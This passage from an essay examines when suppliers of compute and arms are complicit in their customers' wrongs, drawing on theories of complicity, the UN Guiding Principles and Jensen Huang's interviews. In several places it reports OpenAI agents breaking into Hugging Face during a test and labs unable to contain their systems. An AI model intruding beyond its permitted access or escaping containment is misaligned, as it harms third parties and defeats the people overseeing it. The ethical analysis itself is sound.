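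Selling the chips would therefore give the lab 80,000 of them a year early and 20,000 that it would otherwise not have had. The supplier could fairly say that most of the chips would have reached the lab eventually, but the sale would still have made a difference. How much would depend partly on the lab's size, because a lab with a million chips could more easily do without 100,000 of them than a smaller lab could.

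Whether a year's delay matters morally depends largely on how people use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic held back the public release and gave companies early access so they could fix their software. *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit* (Barry, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that other labs would have similar models within six to eighteen months. If a chip shortage delayed a careless lab by another year, defenders would have much longer to prepare.

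Delay can matter even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Police who face a protest this week cannot use tear gas that arrives next year. And if a harm is certain to come, delaying it by a year gives people another year of safety. But delay also holds back benefits such as new cures, and delaying a lab that is more careful than its competitors may leave the public less safe.

### What Huang told Patel

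Patel pressed Huang hardest on sales to China, though he said he was unsure of his own view and was playing devil's advocate. He asked whether Chinese access to the chips needed to train and run a model like Mythos would threaten American security. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on fairly ordinary computing capacity, of which China had plenty, and that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and argued that any extra chips would help it train better models and run more copies of them.

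When Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, Huang called it a lousy analogy. "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves," he said. Patel asked why Chinese companies were then buying from Nvidia. "Because our chips are better," Huang answered. Patel thought these claims conflicted, but Huang said they didn't, because a buyer with only one choice takes it. That explains why a Chinese lab would settle for chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. But Huang also concedes that those chips are not equivalent to Nvidia's, although the argument's factual premise requires them to be.

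Huang's other evidence was that Huawei had just had a record year while Nvidia had lost most of its Chinese business. The previous October, he had said that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to*). These figures show that Nvidia lost customers, but not that those customers found as much computing power elsewhere.

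Huang said little about what a seller is responsible for. Patel asked how it could be good if Chinese companies used Nvidia hardware to find the flaws in American software first. "It's not good," Huang said. "So let's not let it happen." When Patel asked him to acknowledge that selling the chips had a potential downside, he talked about the cost of giving up the world's second-largest computing market. Barry considers Huang's commercial case defensible but calls his answers an evasion, which seems fair on the question of responsibility. Huang did suggest reducing the danger through talks between American and Chinese researchers about what not to use AI for, and through a plentiful supply of the newest chips in the United States.

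Much of his case was a different argument, that it is better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips. If they build on Nvidia's hardware and software, he said, the models they release will run best on American technology when other countries adopt them. This argument implies that the sale changes something for the better, whereas the claim that they would get chips anyway implies that it changes nothing important. Anyone who argues for dependence therefore has to show what the benefit is and weigh it against the harm.

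Both claims could be true if a rival's chips gave the buyer just as much computing power and the only difference was whom the buyer relied on. But Huang also told Patel that computing ecosystems like Nvidia's are hard to replace. He said of the company's work on its computing platform that "if we don't do it, I genuinely believe it doesn't get done". He was talking about developing the technology, not filling a particular order, but customers who cannot easily switch platforms will also find it hard to replace a cancelled order.

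Patel doubted that the Chinese would stay dependent. Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China, he said, without preventing local companies from overtaking them. If he is right, the benefit Huang hopes for may not last. The same trade-off applies to an American lab. If the lab can easily switch suppliers, Nvidia has little influence over how it behaves. If it can't, Nvidia can't excuse a sale by saying that refusing would be futile. Huang's statement in October 2026 that he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer makes sense only if he thinks stopping would make a difference.

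## When a supplier shares in a customer's wrong

Even when a refusal would have made a difference, the customer is the one who does the harm. A supplier may still be *complicit*, meaning that it is responsible for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. People often use the word as a loose insult. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, give it a precise meaning, first by setting aside other kinds of involvement. (Chiara Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières and Robert Goodin is a philosopher. The article summarises their 2013 book of the same name.)

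Suppose an air force bombs a market. If a company's technicians helped plan the raid, they are joint wrongdoers, and each shares full responsibility for the deaths with the pilots. A company that only made the bombs, knowing how the air force would use them, is complicit because it made a secondary contribution of a kind that can help cause the wrong. A caterer that shared a stand with the bomb maker at an arms fair contributed nothing. A rival exporter that heard about the raid beforehand and kept quiet also contributed nothing, though it may be to blame for failing to prevent the deaths. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, call this failure *acquiescence*.

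Silence can become complicity if it encourages the wrongdoer. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an exposition of their book, gives the example of criminals who commit another crime because they know a witness won't report them.

### Knowing contribution

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) sets a low threshold for complicity. The contributor must act voluntarily, know that the action contributes to what someone else is doing, and know that the other person's conduct is wrong. Culpable ignorance counts as knowledge. The contributor doesn't have to want the wrong to happen.

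Soyo_Kim's *Responsibility for Complicity* (2025), a set of notes on Lepora and Goodin's book, quotes the case of a doctor who, for a huge fee, prescribes drugs so that a woman can sedate her husband while she sees her lover. The doctor would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, but Lepora and Goodin still consider the doctor complicit. Arms exporters are in much the same position, since most of them, as Christensen observed, would be just as satisfied if the weapons never reached a battlefield.

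Someone who is complicit has "a case to answer", but may have a good answer. A review of Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* cites Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. Blame for complicity is therefore *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the contributor but other reasons may outweigh it. Stanbury and colleagues add that anyone who is complicit owes a meaningful response, such as challenging the wrong, reducing their own part in it, or openly justifying what they do.

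Complicity also comes in degrees. The British tear gas sold to Hong Kong shows how Lepora and Goodin grade it. When a British firm received its open licence in July 2015, the police had already used British gas on peaceful protesters. If they used the firm's later deliveries in the same way, the sales would come out roughly as follows:

| Factor | The tear-gas firm |
|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Serious, though less so than killing |
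| Voluntariness | Full, since nobody forced the firm to sell |
| Knowledge | High, after the events of September 2014 |
| Centrality | Low, if other suppliers could have filled the order |
| Proximity | Fairly low, since commanders still had to decide to fire the gas |
| Reversibility | Low, since the firm could not recall gas after delivery |
| Planning role | None |
| Shared purpose | None, since the firm wanted only payment |

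Centrality is the factor that bears on the replaceability argument. Lepora and Goodin weight all the ways the wrong might come about by their probability and ask in what share of them the contribution is necessary. If the police would have found other gas in four cases out of five, the firm's centrality is one fifth, which reduces its blame without removing it. In Gregory Mellema's analysis of complicity, as *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes it, someone who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere.

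*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* reports the formula that combines the factors:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The tear-gas firm doesn't share the police's purpose, so its second term is zero, but its first is not. A bank teller whom robbers force to open the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, so both terms are zero. The formula is more useful as a checklist than for calculating blame, because its second term leaves out badness. Someone who eagerly shares the purpose of a petty theft gets as much blame from that term as someone who eagerly shares the purpose of a massacre.

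### Taking part in a shared project

The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases complicity on taking part. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), he discusses the airmen whose bombs together caused the firestorm in Dresden. Hundreds of planes took part, so perhaps no single crew changed the outcome. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the firestorm, because each had a *participatory intention*, meaning that he intended to do his part in what the group was doing. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes Kutz's Complicity Principle, under which a participant is accountable for the joint wrong "independently of the actual difference I make".

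The tear-gas firm seems to have had no such intention. The police were controlling crowds, the firm was earning money, and they had no joint plan. Kutz apparently would therefore not hold the firm complicit, but Lepora and Goodin would. They object that Kutz blurs the difference between contributing to a project from outside and joining it. They point out that the United States could lend Britain ships for its war with Germany without joining the war.

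A defender of Kutz could describe the firm's activity more broadly, as helping to equip the police for crowd control. Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them are for making land mines. The engineer may dislike the mines but is still complicit because of his constant dealings with the company. A supplier that trains the police and maintains their equipment would be more like the engineer than a firm that only ships canisters would be.

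Pauer-Studer thinks this leaves too much room for excuses, because people facing blame choose flattering descriptions of what they do, and some deceive themselves into believing them. She would ask instead whether someone's description of their job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation whose work they share in. Arms companies might fail that test. McEvoy (2025) argues in *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers* that they rely on national security and the state's leadership to present themselves as ethical, but say they are "just a business" when caught misbehaving.

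For sellers, Lepora and Goodin's test seems better. Under Kutz's, a company could avoid complicity by taking no interest in what its customers do, which is a poor reason to excuse it. But Lepora and Goodin's test also covers a power company that knowingly supplies electricity to the police station, so distinguishing among suppliers depends mostly on grading how complicit each one is. Criminal lawyers face a similar choice between requiring knowledge and requiring purpose. Aksenova's *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law* (2021) examines whether executives could be criminally liable for European arms sales to the coalition fighting in Yemen under a statute that covers aiding and abetting "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime.

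Under Kutz's test, a chip maker that sells to anyone on ordinary terms would not be taking part in a lab's project. Amazon would be closer to taking part in Anthropic's, because it owns a stake in the company as well as renting computers to it.

### Three relations to a harm

Companies have a more practical guide in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). They are not binding law, though a later UN note applies them to arms companies. They distinguish three relations between a company and a harm to people's rights. Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017) sets out what each requires, and a cloud company could stand in any of them:

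- **Causing.** The company's generators poison the air around its data centre. It must stop the harm, prevent more of it and provide a remedy.
- **Contributing.** The company presses a lab to release a model before the safety tests are finished, and the model injures people. It must stop and prevent its own contribution, and provide a remedy in proportion to it. It should also use its *leverage*, meaning its power to change the lab's conduct, to reduce whatever harm remains.
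- **Being directly linked.** A lab's model injures people while running on the company's machines, but the company did nothing to bring this about. It must use its leverage, or try to get some, but the Principles don't expect it to provide a remedy.

Whether a supplier contributed to a wrong or was merely linked to it therefore determines whether it helps to pay. Lepora and Goodin would call any knowing sale a contribution. The Principles leave more room for argument, but a supplier that keeps adding capacity after learning that a lab skips its safety tests would find it hard to claim that it was merely linked to the result. Failing to act may also count as contributing, because the official commentary in Shift's *Pillar 2* includes omissions among a company's activities. Lepora and Goodin, by contrast, count a silent bystander as complicit only if the silence could help bring about the wrong.

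John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, wrote in a letter about supply chains that a company with too little leverage should seek more if necessary (Ruggie 2016). He also wrote that ending the relationship "must be an option", particularly when abuses are severe and there is no progress in reasonable time. He was writing about companies that put pressure on their suppliers. A compute supplier would have to put pressure on its customer, which is usually harder, but a shortage of chips makes it easier.

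A supplier can decline to serve a lab before signing a lease, but once it has signed one that neither side can cancel except in a default, it may have no lawful way to leave, however badly the lab behaves. If the danger is a sudden accident, a "reasonable time" to wait for the lab to improve may be short.

### Whether there is a wrong before any disaster

A supplier can be complicit only in somebody else's wrong, and a frontier lab may not have harmed anyone yet. For example, a lab might train a powerful model without the containment its own engineers recommend, to finish ahead of a rival, but the model never escapes and the training hurts nobody. If the lab did nothing wrong, the badness factor in Lepora and Goodin's formula is zero, and a supplier that didn't share the lab's purpose bears no blame for complicity.

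People are morally permitted to impose many risks on each other, as every driver does on pedestrians. The dispute is about unjustified risks, which are too great for the benefit or which reasonable precautions would have removed.

A builder throws bricks off a roof into a busy street because carrying them down takes too long, and none of them hits anyone. On one view, he has already wronged the people below, including those who never noticed, because he risked their safety to save himself some trouble. If a brick had hit someone, his luck would have been worse but his conduct would have been the same. Likewise, if two labs skip the same precautions and one has an accident, only their luck differs. If only the accident made skipping the precautions wrong, neither lab could have known, when it decided to skip them, whether it was acting wrongly.

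Lepora and Goodin's treatment of contributions fits this view well. They judge a contribution by what someone could reasonably have expected at the time, whether or not the wrong later occurred, because morality has to guide people before they act. That doesn't prove that imposing a risk is a wrong, since they are discussing help with a wrong that somebody plans. But it would be strange to judge the helper by what could be expected and the principal only by what happened.

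The opposing view is that the people in the street have lost nothing. They went home uninjured, and most never knew they were in danger. If risk alone wronged people, a reckless training run might wrong everyone alive, and it is hard to say what compensation any of them could claim. Estimates of risk also depend on evidence. Anyone can see that bricks falling on a crowd are dangerous, but one expert may put the chance of losing control of a model at one in a hundred and another at one in a million. Someone who holds this view denies only that the lab has wronged anybody yet. They can still call the lab reckless and want a law to stop it, as the law stops drunk drivers who have not hit anyone.

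Suppose a workmate is handing the builder the bricks. If throwing them is wrong even when they hit nobody, the workmate is complicit from the first brick. Otherwise, he becomes complicit only when one hits somebody. Either way, he should stop handing them over, because someone may get hurt.

A compute supplier is in a similar position. Suppose a training run has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that would kill a million people, and the supplier's refusal has a one in five chance of preventing the run. Refusing would save 200 lives on average. Unless the run has comparable benefits, that is a strong reason to refuse, even if the lab hasn't wronged anyone yet.

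If the accident happens, the supplier cannot easily excuse itself by pointing to the lab's free choice to take the risk. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, compares a man who asks a friend to commit a murder, with a 60% chance that the friend will do it, to a man who builds a killing machine that works 60% of the time. If the victim dies, he argues, the two men are liable on the same basis, since each culpably caused the death. He says the same of someone who supplies an armed robber with a gun for a quarter of the loot. All three know they are contributing to a crime, and the first two intend a death, so a compute supplier would be much less culpable. But the reasoning suggests that the supplier would be responsible for its own decision to take the risk, as well as for its part in the lab's decision.

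The two views differ most when nothing goes wrong. A supplier might sell for ten years to a lab it knows to be reckless, without an accident. If imposing unjustified risk is a wrong, the supplier was complicit throughout, even though no one was hurt, and the people it helped to endanger can ask what it knew and whether it used its leverage. They have no injuries to be compensated for, so the supplier could respond adequately by disclosing the danger and changing how it sells. If imposing such risk is not a wrong, the supplier was not complicit in any wrong, and those people can complain only that it took a bad gamble and was lucky.

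The view that unjustified risk is a wrong seems more convincing, at least when a lab ignores precautions that its own staff recommend. The best objection is that estimates of risk are uncertain. This objection helps suppliers more than labs, because suppliers see less of what happens inside the labs. How much it helps a supplier depends on what the supplier could have found out. Lepora and Goodin hold contributors responsible for what they could have learned with the time and effort they ought to have spent. A cloud company with a contract worth tens of billions of dollars can ask for a lab's test results, but a reseller with a few hundred chips may get no reply. After the break-in at Hugging Face, any large supplier to OpenAI had good reason to ask for such results.

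The dispute does not arise under the Guiding Principles, because a company can only "seek to prevent" a harm that has not happened yet. Alwishewa likewise argues that banks and brokers in the arms trade, as well as manufacturers, have preventive responsibilities. Under that approach, a lab's financiers would also have to consider the risk before any disaster.

On either view, the lab did no wrong if it took proper care and the risk was worth taking. A supplier that had good reason to believe both conditions were met is not complicit, even if an accident happens.

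## The defence that the customer is legitimate

Asked how careful its customer is, a supplier may answer that finding out is not its job. The customer is a lawful government or a registered company, and what it does with the goods is its own affair. This is the *legitimate-customer defence*. Unlike the replaceability argument, it doesn't depend on what rival sellers would do, so even a sole supplier can use it. It has three premises:

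1. The buyer has lawful standing to hold the goods.
2. Because of that standing, the buyer is the one answerable for their use.
3. The seller has neither the authority nor the knowledge to second-guess the buyer.

If all three are true, the seller is not answerable for harm that the buyer does.

Arms makers seldom set out the whole argument, but parts of it appear in what they publish. In January 2013 Rolls-Royce announced a four-year contract to repair the engines of Saudi Arabia's Tornado jets and supply parts for them. Amnesty International's *Outsourcing Responsibility* (2019) quotes a Rolls-Royce executive calling the Royal Saudi Air Force "a longstanding and valued customer". He took the argument's first premise for granted, though he was not answering critics.

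Lockheed Martin, the American maker of the F-35 fighter, came closer to stating the other two in its 2024 proxy statement to shareholders. The directors were explaining why they would not set a target for carbon emissions from customers' aircraft. They wrote that governments "control the ultimate end use of products" and that customers don't tell contractors how they use them. They also wrote that the US government and its allies, "not our Company, decide how and when to use" what they buy. The company could use the same argument to disclaim responsibility for how its customers use bombs.

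Other shareholders had asked whether the company's lobbying matched its human rights policy, and mentioned a $3 billion deal to sell 25 F-35s to Israel. The directors objected that these shareholders wanted the company to refuse certain allies "despite the government's desire for us to sell the planes". They added that the F-35 strengthens human rights by helping to deter conflict, but that is a claim about good results and would need separate evidence.

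### Three lawful customers

The defence looks different depending on who is buying:

- A recognised government wants bombs for its air force, which has a record of unlawful strikes on civilians.
- A licensed pharmacy in a town with 2,000 adults orders a million opioid painkillers a year.
- An incorporated AI lab wants compute to train its next model, and says that it cannot yet contain the systems it already has.

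The pharmacy and the lab are invented examples, but the air force has real counterparts. Amnesty reports repeated violations in Yemen of the rules that protect civilians in war.

All three customers satisfy the first premise, but their legal standing is evidence of different things. Diplomatic recognition settles who may act for a country, and governments often recognise regimes that Christensen would call outlaw states. A pharmacy's licence is better evidence of how the buyer will behave, because an official has checked that the pharmacist is qualified to handle drugs. Incorporation is very weak evidence of this, because in most places anyone can register a company by filing some forms and paying a fee, and nobody checks whether the founders can keep an AI agent inside a test environment.

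Legal standing is not the same as moral legitimacy, since a lawful government may oppress its people and rebels with no legal standing may have a just cause. Sellers still have some reason to respect legal standing, because a company that ignored it would be arming whichever side it favoured. That is a reason to refuse customers who lack legal standing, but it doesn't show that a company may sell to everyone who has it.

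A customer may also be fit to buy in general but unfit to make a particular purchase. Suppose one adult in ten in the pharmacy's town needs 100 opioid pills during the year. The pharmacy can then dispense 20,000 to them, a fiftieth of what it ordered. Even if every adult took a pill every day, the town would use only 730,000. The wholesaler can accept that the licence is genuine and still see that many of the pills must be going somewhere else.

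The air force's record makes it unfit to buy bombs, but it may be fit to buy anti-aircraft missiles, because the government still has a population to defend and such missiles are of little use against a village.

The size of the lab's order proves nothing, since training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute. The problem is that the lab will build more than it can control. It might be fit to rent machines for research on containment, or for serving a model it has tested thoroughly, but not for training a more capable one. This distinction is harder to enforce for compute than for weapons, because the same accelerators can often do all of these jobs.

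### Who answers for the harm

The second premise is right that the buyer is answerable: the commander who chose the target answers for the strike, and the lab answers for its training run. But the seller's defence works only if nobody else is answerable too. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a wrongdoer can be fully to blame while the people who helped still have a case to answer. The UN Guiding Principles treat companies similarly. Under the official commentary, quoted by Amnesty, a company's responsibility exists whether or not states meet their own obligations, and "does not diminish those obligations". McEvoy rejects the assumption that arms makers are "morally separable from product usage" when the harm is largely known in advance.

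A better argument for leaving responsibility with the buyer is that sharing it might weaken it. If a cloud company has approved a lab's safety plan, the lab may relax, and after an accident each may blame the other. This is a good reason for the cloud company to make clear that it isn't certifying the lab's safety, but a weak reason to supply a lab it already knows to be unsafe.

The premise also assumes that the buyer will answer for the harm. If an air force bombs people in another country, they can't vote its government out of office and may find no court willing to hear them. A lab is easier to sue, but it can pay only what it has. If an accident killed a million people, compensation of $10 million for each would come to $10 trillion, which is more than any lab is worth. When the buyer can't compensate the victims, excusing the seller may leave them without redress.

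### What the seller can know

"We don't run other people's companies," Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in October 2026, in an interview carried by The Straits Times. He was right that a chip company has no authority over a lab's experiments, just as Lockheed Martin has none over an air force's targets. But a company can stop selling to a customer without having authority over it, as firms regularly do when they turn away buyers with bad credit.

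Nvidia may already be vetting some customers. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. More than half of its existing customers in the region failed the first round, though they could make changes and reapply. The report relied on three unnamed sources and Reuters could not confirm it, according to SMARTmania's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI*. If the report is true, Nvidia can examine its customers when it has a reason to. But Nvidia was checking for diversion, which is probably easier to judge than whether a lab's experiments are safe.

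Lack of knowledge is a better excuse, but only a partial one. Militaries do keep secrets, and Lockheed Martin says that national security would limit what customers could tell it. Yet in the same document, without customers' reports on how they use its products, the company estimates that this use is the largest source of its Scope 3 emissions, which are those from its suppliers and customers. It also says that talking to customers helps it understand their "needs and perspectives". A company that knows this much about its customers can find out whether a customer's air force has been accused of bombing civilians.

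Sometimes outsiders tell a company directly about the misuse of its weapons. In September and October 2018, Amnesty wrote to 22 arms companies about their *human rights due diligence*, a company's process for finding, reducing and answering for harm linked to its business. Where relevant, Amnesty also raised specific concerns about the use of a company's weapons in serious violations. Eight companies replied, all of them suppliers to the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen. A company that has received such a letter may dispute the evidence, but it can no longer claim to be unaware of the concerns.

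A seller can still be honestly ignorant if it sees only part of what a customer is doing. If the pharmacy divided its order equally among fifty wholesalers, each would receive an order for 20,000 pills, exactly what the town could use. Labs also buy from several suppliers, usually for ordinary commercial reasons, so no single cloud company may see everything a lab is doing. In the third case, however, the supplier doesn't have to infer anything, because the lab has said that it can't contain its systems.

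### What a bad record changes

A government that bombs hospitals keeps its legal standing as a buyer, but its record gives the seller evidence about what it will do next. Suppose that one air force in ten is careless about civilians, and that in any year of fighting a careless air force has an 80% chance of bombing a hospital or a market, while a careful one has a 20% chance of doing so by mistake. A seller that knows nothing else about its customer should start with a 10% chance that the customer is careless. That chance rises to about 31% after one year with such a strike, 64% after two, and 88% after three.

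These figures are made up and are based on treating each year as independent evidence, but they show why a pattern matters much more than a single incident, and why a seller has to keep reassessing its customers. Rolls-Royce announced its contract in January 2013, and the Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen in March 2015. The company could not have weighed that campaign when it signed, but the contract had almost two years left when the bombing started. Amnesty reports that in the conflict the coalition has used Tornado engines of the type covered by the contract, and that Rolls-Royce earned £1.107 billion in revenue from Saudi Arabia between 2015 and 2017.

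Amnesty wants arms companies to vet their clients' past performance against human rights benchmarks, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amnesty International report finds arms companies failing to address human rights risks*. Vetting should also consider whether a client has improved. A government's record is a good guide to how it will use the next delivery if it has denied wrongdoing, but a poorer one if it has investigated past strikes, punished those responsible and changed how it chooses targets.

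A lab's admission that it can't contain its systems is harder to weigh, because the lab may only be more honest than a rival with the same problem. If suppliers cut off only the labs that admit to such problems, labs will learn to keep quiet. A supplier should therefore ask every lab it serves the same questions, and shouldn't treat a refusal to answer as reassuring.

### Huang's interview with Ezra Klein

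The New York Times published the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Huang on 23 September 2026, when Huang was still Nvidia's chief executive. He has since resigned (RTTNews, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Resigns; Stock Down 10%*, 2026). Much of the interview concerned the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, which Nvidia now owns. Klein mentioned a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang disagreed, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), and said that nobody was pushing the labs to release untested products.

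TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) quotes Huang as saying, "These are companies with agency." He said that if he believed he was about to launch an unsafe product, he could simply not launch it. If labs said there was no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great. He also mentioned civil and criminal liability.

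The first claim supports the second premise of the defence. If competition forced labs to take risks, some of the blame might belong to the companies that equip every competitor. A lab that is free to stop has less of an excuse, and its suppliers can more easily say the choice was the lab's. But unless a contract prevents it, Nvidia can decide not to ship a chip, just as a lab can decide not to release a model.

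The second claim undercuts the defence. Huang would close a lab that had broken no rule about who may own chips, so he evidently doesn't think legal status is all that matters. A supplier would need no secret knowledge to make the same judgment, since it would be taking the lab at its word. It would be very odd for a supplier to believe that a lab should not be operating but that there is nothing wrong with selling it the means to operate.

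Huang could reply that by "we" he meant society, acting through governments and courts. Similarly, a brewer may think a rowdy bar should lose its licence but keep delivering beer until the council acts. Huang did prefer to rely on public authorities. He told Klein that there were already plenty of laws and regulations and said, "Apply it." Roach (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* that Huang does not oppose regulation as such. But the brewer can reasonably wait because another month of noise does limited harm, and a supplier that expects intolerable damage to humanity can't use that excuse.

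Huang was talking about labs that see no way to contain their experiments, whereas the lab in the third case says only that it can't do so yet. He regards containment as an engineering problem that testers solve by isolating agents properly. His advice not to ship an unready product wouldn't be enough here, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. The lab would have to stop the dangerous experiments until it could contain them. A supplier that followed Huang's reasoning would refuse capacity for those experiments, but could keep supplying the lab's safer work if it could tell the two apart.

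Together, his two claims support the defence when a lab has its systems under control, but defeat it when a lab admits that it can't contain them. For labs in between, much depends on what suppliers can find out. Huang told Klein that he supported outside safety auditors. If labs shared the auditors' findings with suppliers, it would be much harder for suppliers to plead ignorance.

### Why suppliers should be slow to judge

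There is still a good case for not expecting most suppliers to judge their customers. A regulator can demand documents, employ specialists and hear appeals, and a chip company is usually worse at all of this. If every company that served a lab investigated it, down to the electricity supplier, the lab would face dozens of overlapping inquiries and possibly conflicting demands. It seems better for public bodies to judge how labs behave and for suppliers to concentrate on supplying them. Amnesty found that none of the arms companies that replied to it were carrying out adequate due diligence. It concluded that they should do better, but a defender of this division of labour could conclude that companies are poorly suited to judging their customers.

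The division of labour works only if someone is judging the customer. A drug wholesaler can report a suspicious pharmacy to a regulator, though it shouldn't send the pills in the meantime. (In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need.) A sovereign government has no regulator above it, although the arms exporter's own government may refuse a licence. Whether a licence settles the seller's responsibility is a separate question. In the United States, an AI lab doesn't need a licence to train a model, so if its supplier leaves the judging to others, there may be nobody to do it before an accident happens.

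The fear that private companies will govern their customers is more serious, especially when the supplier is as dominant as Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* mentions industry fears that Huang might retaliate in how he allocates chips, which he denied. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic and also compete with it, so either could profit from declaring it unsafe. Nobody elected these companies, and a lab they cut off might have nowhere to appeal. If suppliers acted together, they would raise further suspicions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving.

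A supplier can make its power to refuse customers harder to abuse by publishing its grounds for refusal, applying them to every customer and letting an outside auditor establish the facts. The grounds should also be narrow, because a supplier that refuses labs for being "irresponsible", without saying what that means, can cut off almost anybody. A rule against supplying labs that admit they can't contain their agents leaves little room to settle scores.

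Equal access remains a concern. Small countries without arms industries depend on foreign sellers, and new labs depend on chip companies willing to sell to unknown customers. If suppliers chose customers by reputation, established ones would have an advantage whether or not they were safer. Caution can also hurt innocent people. If wholesalers refused every unusually large opioid order, a pharmacy beside a cancer hospital would run out and its patients would suffer.

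This is a strong reason to ask questions before refusing, but a weaker one to supply a frontier lab regardless of its answers, partly because access to compute on that scale is already far from equal. Suppliers negotiate the largest contracts individually and own stakes in some of their customers. Equal treatment also means applying the same test to every customer, even if the results differ. The pharmacy beside the hospital can point to its patients to explain its order, while the one in the small town can't account for a million pills.

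## Whether a government licence settles the seller's responsibility

Arms exporters usually need a licence from their own government, and British and European rules require officials to refuse one if they see a clear risk that the buyer will use the goods in serious violations of the laws of war. Many arms companies conclude that the state made the decision to sell and is therefore responsible for any harm that follows.

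The view that a government licence settles the seller's responsibility has some merit. Ministers have advice from diplomats and intelligence services, and they can be voted out. A company that refuses a sale its government has approved is, in a small way, conducting foreign policy without having been elected to do so.

A licence permits a sale but does not require it, so a licensed seller has a much weaker excuse than a company whose government forced it to sell. In February 2024 Itochu, a Japanese trading company, dropped a cooperation agreement with Elbit Systems, one of Israel's largest arms makers, after the International Court of Justice issued an order in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. Itochu had made the agreement at the request of Japan's defence ministry. Baydas (2025), in *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry*, takes the decision as a sign that some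 companies accept a responsibility of their own.

### What the United Nations asks of arms companies

*Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, an August 2022 information note from the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, argues that a government licence does not relieve an arms company of its own responsibility. Under the UN Guiding Principles, which the note applies, a company must respect human rights whether or not its government does. The note points out that the drug industry is also heavily regulated and licensed, yet has recognised a separate responsibility.

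A company with a licence to supply guided bombs to an air force at war should still carry out human rights due diligence on the sale, according to the Working Group, and the war calls for closer scrutiny. How much it must do depends on its place in the supply chain and on the risk, so the bomb maker must do more than the firm that ships the bombs. The Working Group also says the company should tell the public how it assesses such risks, give victims a way to complain, and stop using foreign operations to evade export controls at home. If it has contributed to abuses, it should help to remedy them, which can include paying compensation.

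None of this is binding on companies. The note's best argument for it is that officials weigh other things besides risk when they decide on licences. Arms companies equip their own country's forces, and senior officials often go on to work for them. Their factories bring jobs to lawmakers' districts. Sales also keep allies friendly and stop rival states from arming them instead.

These pressures affect how much a company can learn from getting a licence. Suppose ten of 100 proposed sales are dangerous, and officials spot eight of the ten. If they refuse all eight, two of the 92 licensed sales are dangerous, or about 2%. If they approve six of the eight to please allies or protect jobs, eight of the 98 licensed sales are dangerous, or about 8%. With no licensing, the figure would be 10%. A company that sells to an important ally should suspect that its licence is weaker evidence that the sale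 is safe.

American sales during the war in Yemen give grounds for that suspicion. Baydas cites official figures showing that the Department of Defense administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between 2015 and 2021. UN experts had found that some of the Saudi-led coalition's air strikes were indiscriminate and might be war crimes. American law prohibits arming governments that consistently commit gross violations of human rights.

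In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from sales in China in exchange for export licences, according to *What to know about the Trump administration's deal with AI chipmakers*, an ABC News report carried by My Central Oregon. Officials may also have thought the risk acceptable, but a company that pays for its licence can hardly treat it as purely a judgement about the buyer.

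### What the companies say

Baydas directs a programme at the American Bar Association's Center for Human Rights, which published due diligence guidance for the industry in 2022. Drawing on the centre's research, she reports that arms companies consider themselves exempt from the Guiding Principles because of their close ties to the governments that license them. They also argue that licensing checks are sufficient and could protect them from liability. The UN Working Group, citing Amnesty's 2019 report, likewise says that many arms companies present legal compliance and government approval as a substitute for due diligence.

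One of the companies' more specific objections is that a foreign military will not tell a supplier how it chooses targets. Baydas answers that arms deals often include years of training, maintenance and upgrades, during which the seller learns a good deal about the user. She adds that sellers can write a duty to cooperate into the contract. Her answer works well for BAE Systems, which will support Türkiye's Typhoons for years, but less well for a firm that sells one shipment of rifles and has no further contact with the buyer.

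Companies can also argue that they are engineers with no special knowledge of the laws of war, but they already employ specialists in export law and could hire specialists in human rights. The Canadian Commercial Corporation, a state body that helps Canadian firms win contracts with foreign governments, already has defence companies fill in a checklist about their due diligence.

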